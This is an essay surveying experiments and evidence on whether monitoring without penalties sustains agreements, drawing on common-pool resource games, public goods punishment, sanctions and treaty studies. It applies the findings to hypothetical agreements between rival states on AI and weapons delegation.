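Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1651 that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested this idea on a shared resource, such as a fishery, which people can ruin if each takes as much as they like. Ostrom (2002), in *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*, describes the design and results of the series of experiments.

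Eight players each received 10 or 25 tokens per round. They could put them in a safe investment with a fixed return or in the shared resource, which paid everyone less as more tokens went in. The group earned most with 36 tokens in the resource. Eight selfish players would be expected to put in 64 and earn 39% of the largest possible gain. Players with 25 tokens did worse than that.

| What players with 25 tokens could do | Share of the largest possible gain | After subtracting fees and fines |
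|---|---|---|
| Choose, without talking | 21% | 21% |
| Talk once | 55% | 55% |
| Talk before every round | 73% | 73% |
| Pay a fee to fine one another, without talking | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once, then fine one another | 85% | 67% |
| Talk, then vote to adopt fines | 93% | 90% |

Talk alone helped a great deal, although nobody could enforce a promise. Players in those games saw only the total, so they could learn that someone had cheated but not who. They used the talks to agree on shares and to scold the unknown cheats. Working out the best total does not explain all of the benefit. When the economist Robert Moir told players the best joint strategy in another experiment, they took less in the next round but not in later ones.

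This qualifies the first section's rule that nobody is deterred from a breach that carries no penalty. Many people keep a promise if they expect others to, so they lose something by cheating even when nobody fines them. But the effect is weaker when the temptation to cheat is stronger. When players could talk before every round, those with 10 tokens reached 99% of the possible gain, while those with 25 reached 73%. Ostrom compares the first group to farmers cutting a forest with handsaws and the second to farmers using chainsaws.

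Players who could fine one another but not talk used fines too much. The fines raised the harvest but cost more than the gain was worth. In a later experiment, players moved around a screen collecting tokens. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) reported that talking again improved joint results, while costly fines did not improve the harvest.

Groups that talked and then voted for fines did best, and their members broke only 4% of their agreements. But the groups chose for themselves whether to have fines, so those that voted for them may have been more cooperative to begin with.

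### Seeing who cheated, with and without a penalty

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) separated detection from punishment more cleanly. They put 112 students in Zurich into groups of four. In each of ten rounds, every player received 20 tokens and could keep them or contribute some to a common project. Each contributed token returned 0.4 tokens to every member, so it cost the contributor a net 0.6 tokens and brought the group 1.6.

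In half the games, players could then see what each member had contributed and assign punishment points. Each point cut the target's earnings for that round by 10%. One point cost the punisher 1 token, and ten points cost 30.

Suppose three players contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing. The fourth earns 20 + 24 = 44 tokens, instead of the 32 that each player earns when all contribute. If each of the others assigns him one punishment point, he loses 30% and ends up with 30.8, less than if he had contributed. Punishing him costs each of the others 1 token.

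| Average contribution out of 20 tokens | Same four players throughout | New group every round |
|---|---|---|
| No punishment, all rounds | 7.5 | 3.7 |
| No punishment, last round | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Punishment, all rounds | 17.0 | 11.5 |
| Punishment, last round | 18.2 | 12.3 |

In the last round, players had nothing to gain from punishing others, because there were no later rounds in which behaviour could improve. Contributions stayed high anyway, probably because players expected others to be angry enough to punish low contributors. In groups whose members stayed together, a player who gave 14 to 20 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average, which cut his earnings for the round by about two thirds.

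In most of the games without punishment, players saw only their group's total. Fehr and Gächter therefore ran two extra sessions in which players saw what each member had given but could not punish anyone. Contributions were the same as when players saw only the total. They also cite earlier experiments in which showing individual contributions left cooperation unchanged or slightly reduced it.

The punishment was unusually easy, though, because spending one token imposed a large fine and the target could not retaliate. When Nikos Nikiforakis let players retaliate in a 2008 experiment, cooperators punished less and cooperation broke down. The same year, Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter reported on similar games in 16 cities around the world. In some cities, players often punished those who had contributed most, probably partly in revenge for earlier fines. A government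 accused of a breach may likewise answer sanctions with its own, even if it accepts the finding.

Punishment can also take time to produce a net benefit. In another 2008 experiment, Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton compared games of 10 and 50 rounds. Punishment made the groups better off overall only in the long games, where members eventually cooperated without having to punish much.

### Promises that others can only grade

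Under the Paris climate agreement of 2015, countries set their own targets, then report and review progress, with no penalty for falling short. The promises AI companies signed at the White House work in much the same way. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, reproduced the approach with 195 German students in groups of five.

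Each player had 5 black chips worth €0.10 each and 15 red chips worth €1 each. Every chip contributed paid each player €0.05. If the group contributed 50 chips or fewer, a catastrophe cost each player €20. Each chip beyond 50 cut the chance of catastrophe by two percentage points. Contributing a red chip beyond the first 50 therefore cost a player €1 and was worth €0.45 to that player and €2.25 to the whole group.

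The players chose a group target, announced individual pledges and then contributed in two stages. They could all see one another's pledges and contributions. In three of the four versions, the players also graded one another on the German school scale from 1 (very good) to 6, either before contributing, between the two stages or at the end. The grades did not affect anyone's earnings.

Grading raised targets and pledges more than it raised contributions. Contributions rose most, by 19% compared with no grading, when players knew that grading would come at the end, and the average chance of catastrophe fell from 84% to 62%. The difference was of borderline statistical significance, and the other two versions had no clear effect on contributions. Players who pledged little gave little, but those who pledged a lot did not always give a lot. By the end, players were giving lower grades to high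 pledges because so many had been broken.

*Pledge-and-review in the laboratory* (Lippert and Tremewan, 2021) found a more lasting benefit, but its players could impose a real penalty. Two players each pledged up to 12 units, and each unit contributed was worth 0.75 to each player. The pledges took effect only if both players accepted them. Otherwise each player received 12, as if neither had contributed.

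If one player pledged 12 and the other 6, they would earn 13.5 and 19.5 respectively. By rejecting the deal, the generous player gave up 1.5 and cost the other 7.5. This raised contributions through all 20 rounds. The increase did not last as long when players pledged without knowing how much each would receive if the deal failed. They then seemed readier to excuse a low pledge.

Players in this game could not break a pledge once both had accepted it, so the experiment shows how to get a fair promise but not how to enforce one. Rivals negotiating limits on delegation could gain from the same rule, that no promise takes effect until each side has seen and accepted the other's.

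### When the players will meet again

Players who have no formal penalty can still answer a breach in kind if they expect to meet again. Suppose that after every round there is a chance δ of another, so that a country can expect δ/(1 − δ) more rounds. Cheating once gains it T − C. If its rival detects this and drops its own restraint for good, the cheater loses C − R in every later round. Cheating does not pay if

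p × (C − R) × δ / (1 − δ) ≥ T − C

In the first section's prisoner's dilemma, T is 4, C is 3 and R is 2.

| Chance of another round (δ) | Further rounds expected | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 100% |
| 75% | 3 | 33% |
| 90% | 9 | 11% |

The longer the relationship is likely to last, the less detection is needed. Players in laboratory experiments also cooperate more when further rounds are likely. Pedro Dal Bó reported in 2005 that players cooperated about 9% of the time when they met once, and about 38% of the time when there was a 75% chance of another round. When they knew which round was the last, cooperation had largely collapsed by that round. In his later experiments with Guillaume Fréchette, repeated play often failed to produce cooperation unless the gains from cooperating were large and the game was likely to continue.

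Who sees the record also matters. John Duffy and Jack Ochs reported in 2009 that pairs who stayed together learned to cooperate, while players who kept meeting new partners did not, even when they were told something about a partner's past behaviour. Gabriele Camera and Marco Casari used groups of four strangers, with a 95% chance of another round. Players cooperated more when they could see what each identified member had done before, but a record without identities did not help much. A report that a party had automated its batteries would be of similarly little use if it did not name the party.

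### Monitoring outside the laboratory

In a project that Tara Slough and colleagues described in 2021, researchers in six countries introduced regular community monitoring of forests or water in 400 communities and compared them with 347 others. Monitoring slightly reduced use of the resource and made users somewhat more satisfied. Villagers often know one another, however, so neighbours can informally punish someone they see overusing a well, even if there is no official penalty.

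Benjamin Olken compared two kinds of monitoring in more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads. Telling some villages that government auditors would certainly examine their project, when the usual chance was 4%, cut the share of spending that went missing by about eight percentage points. Inviting more villagers to the meetings where officials accounted for the money had little effect on average. The auditors could report officials for prosecution and read their findings out in public, while the villagers could do little more than complain.

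The clearest test of detection without enforcement came about by accident in Rajasthan, India, where many government nurses did not turn up for work. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (2008), by Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and Rachel Glennerster, describes the experiment. A charity recorded the nurses' attendance, and the local government promised to cut the pay of the worst absentees. Attendance improved greatly at first, but the health administration then began to excuse more and more absences. Eighteen months after the scheme started, it had no effect, although the charity was still recording attendance.

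A penalty that is unlikely to be imposed also does little good. In ten Colombian villages, local people played a game about how much time to spend harvesting a forest. Players in five villages could talk to each other, while those in the other five faced an official limit, with a 1-in-16 chance of inspection each round and a fine for exceeding it. The players who faced the limit harvested more than those who could talk.

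Ostrom's research group also screened more than 500 case studies of fisheries, irrigation systems and similar resources. It found active monitoring and local penalties in all the groups that had organised themselves, and no case where users answered a breach by abandoning all restraint, as in the calculation above. The systems that lasted usually began with a small penalty and increased it for repeated breaches, which suits small violations better than ending the agreement would.

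### How often sanctions work

The best-known count of economic sanctions comes from Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott. Their 1990 edition covered 115 cases since 1914 and rated 40 of them (35%) successful. They scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the target gave way and on how much the sanctions contributed, then multiplied the two scores. A product of 9 or more counted as success, even if the target had given way only in part or other pressure had helped.

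Robert Pape re-examined the 40 successes in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) and accepted five. He thought force or the threat of it had decided 18 of the others, six were trade disputes rather than sanctions, and three were unclear. In the remaining eight, he found no evidence that the target had made the concession. On his count, the success rate was about 4%.

Elliott replied that she and her colleagues had never claimed that sanctions worked alone. Both counts are defensible, but they measure different things. Pape asked how often sanctions can replace force, which matters if nobody is willing to fight. The larger figure is more useful to a government choosing among several kinds of pressure, though it requires a difficult judgment about how much the sanctions contributed.

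Newer datasets are much larger but have the same problem. The Global Sanctions Data Base started with 729 sanctions imposed between 1950 and 2016, and its compilers judge success largely from official statements. These may overstate success, since governments like to announce that their policies have worked.

The threat of sanctions also prevents some cheating. Suppose 100 governments are tempted to cheat, and the threat stops 80. The other 20 cheat and are sanctioned, and four of them then stop. Counting only imposed sanctions gives a 20% success rate, although the threat or the penalty stopped 84 of the 100. The governments that cheat anyway are also likely to be those that care least about the penalty.

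Nicholas Miller found this pattern in nuclear proliferation. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), he argued that American sanctions became a credible threat in the late 1970s, when Congress wrote them into law. Since then, they have seldom stopped an existing weapons programme, but countries that depended heavily on the United States have largely stopped starting new ones. The governments that still faced sanctions were mostly isolated, a description that fits Iran and North Korea reasonably well. A written penalty could therefore deter a country that needs its rival's trade, but neither the United States nor China depends on the other as heavily as those countries depended on the United States.

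### What treaties contain and what they achieve

Many treaties leave out enforcement. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos drew a random sample from the United Nations' collection of treaties, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. In 2007 she reported that only about half had any procedure for settling disputes, which is a much weaker tool than a penalty. Treaties that gave members a strong temptation to cheat were more likely to include such a procedure, so a treaty without one may not need it.

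In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Steven Hoffman and colleagues collected 224 studies and combined the results of the 82 better ones. Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects, but treaties on the environment, human rights, security and other subjects mostly did not. Enforcement mechanisms were the only feature within negotiators' control that seemed able to improve those other treaties.

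The study by Hoffman and colleagues is probably the best general evidence that monitoring needs to be backed by penalties, but it is not an experiment. States may accept enforcement mainly in treaties they already mean to keep, which would make enforcement look more effective than it is. They also concluded that successful treaties worked through social pressure and shared norms rather than slow legal processes. Penalties may matter partly because they persuade governments that others take the rule seriously.

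### Help or punishment

Lawyers and political scientists have argued since the 1990s about whether treaties need penalties. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes held that governments generally try to keep their treaties, because negotiation lets them avoid promises that harm their interests and officials find it easier to follow a settled rule than to keep reconsidering it. In their view, states that break a treaty usually do so because the text is ambiguous, they lack money or skill, or they need more time.

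If Chayes and Chayes are right, sanctions address the wrong problem. They recommended openness about what each state is doing, help for states that cannot comply, and patient discussion of disputes. The Montreal Protocol's committee takes much the same approach. Chayes and Chayes also noted that sanctions are expensive to organise and that states seldom use them.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that compliance is high, but mostly because treaties require little more than states would do anyway. They called a treaty "deep" if it requires a large change in behaviour. Deeper treaties bring larger gains but also increase the temptation to cheat, so they need stronger punishment.

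Suppose each unit of Northland's restraint is worth 6 to Southland, while *d* units of its own restraint cost Southland *d*². If Southland complies, it gets 6*d* − *d*². If it cheats unnoticed, it gets 6*d*. If Northland catches it, the agreement ends, and without an agreement both get nothing. The first section's formula gives a required detection chance of *d*/6.

| Units of restraint | Value of complying | Value of unnoticed cheating | Detection and response needed |
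|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 17% |
| 2 | 8 | 12 | 33% |
| 3 | 9 | 18 | 50% |

If Southland sees only a 20% chance that cheating would be caught and answered, the two states can sustain the agreement with one unit of restraint. Both will comply fully, but they give up the gain from a better agreement, so their compliance doesn't show that treaties need no stronger penalties. To sustain three units at the same odds, a caught cheater would have to end up 27 worse off than with no agreement.

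Later research mostly supports Downs and his co-authors on deliberate breaches. Beth Simmons reported in 2000 that countries that had promised the International Monetary Fund not to restrict currency payments were more likely to keep payments free. In 2005 Jana von Stein found that much of this difference existed before the promise, because the countries that signed were already likely to behave that way. Hoffman and colleagues' finding about enforcement also supports Downs and his co-authors, as do the laboratory games in which players could see cheating but not fine it.

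Chayes and Chayes were right, however, about the many other breaches that come from a lack of money or skill. The shared-resource experiments also support a mixed approach, since groups did best when they discussed the rule and then agreed on the fines. In 2002 the Swedish political scientist Jonas Tallberg found that in the European Union, too, help and penalties work best together, because help deals with honest failures and penalties with the rest.

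Ronald Mitchell's work on oil pollution shows how the wording of a rule can make it easier to verify and enforce. Early treaties limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, where inspectors could hardly ever prove a breach. Later rules required tankers to carry equipment that reduced the need to discharge oil. Inspectors could check for it in port, governments could detain ships without it, and owners needed the right papers to insure a ship. In 1994 Mitchell reported that almost all tankers had the equipment, though it was expensive and owners had often ignored the discharge limits.

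A delegation agreement could do the same by requiring air-defence batteries to have a physical switch that an officer must press, instead of relying on a promise that officers will approve each shot. Inspectors could look for the switch. However, no insurer or port authority could penalize Southland for leaving it out, so the rule would be easier to check but not much easier to enforce.

### Students, past treaties and AI rivals

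Laboratory players differ from governments in ways that could change the results. They risk a few dozen euros or dollars, know every payoff in advance and cannot leave the game. In most experiments the players are equal, and the victim of a breach can punish it within a minute. Northland's leaders might not know for years how much Southland gained from its batteries, and a wrong response could start a war.

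Students also decide for themselves, while governments decide through committees, armed forces and elections. Psychologists have repeatedly found that groups behave more competitively towards each other than individuals do in similar games, so experiments may make cooperation between rivals look too easy. Experienced officials may also differ from students. Emilie Hafner-Burton and colleagues reported in 2014 that an enforcement mechanism made the American policy elites they tested more willing to ratify a trade treaty. The fear that penalties deter countries from joining may therefore be overstated, at least for trade.

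The results of the repeated-game experiments depend on there being a next round. Some people in AI companies and governments believe that the first to build a far more capable system would gain a permanent lead. A government that believed this would see the breach that secured that lead as the last round. Players who know that a game is about to end usually cheat, even if everyone will see them do it. The experiments therefore give little reason for confidence about research on the most advanced AI. They are more encouraging about routine delegation, such as air-defence patrols or changes to customer software, where rivals expect to deal with each other for years.

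Large samples of treaties have a different gap. They include hundreds of agreements on trade, fisheries and human rights, but very few in which one great power caught another cheating on something it thought vital. In two such cases, the Soviet Union gave up its radar at Krasnoyarsk, while Russia kept its 9M729 missile. There are too few such cases to estimate how often a breach of this kind ends in compliance, and none involved a breach that a software update could complete overnight.
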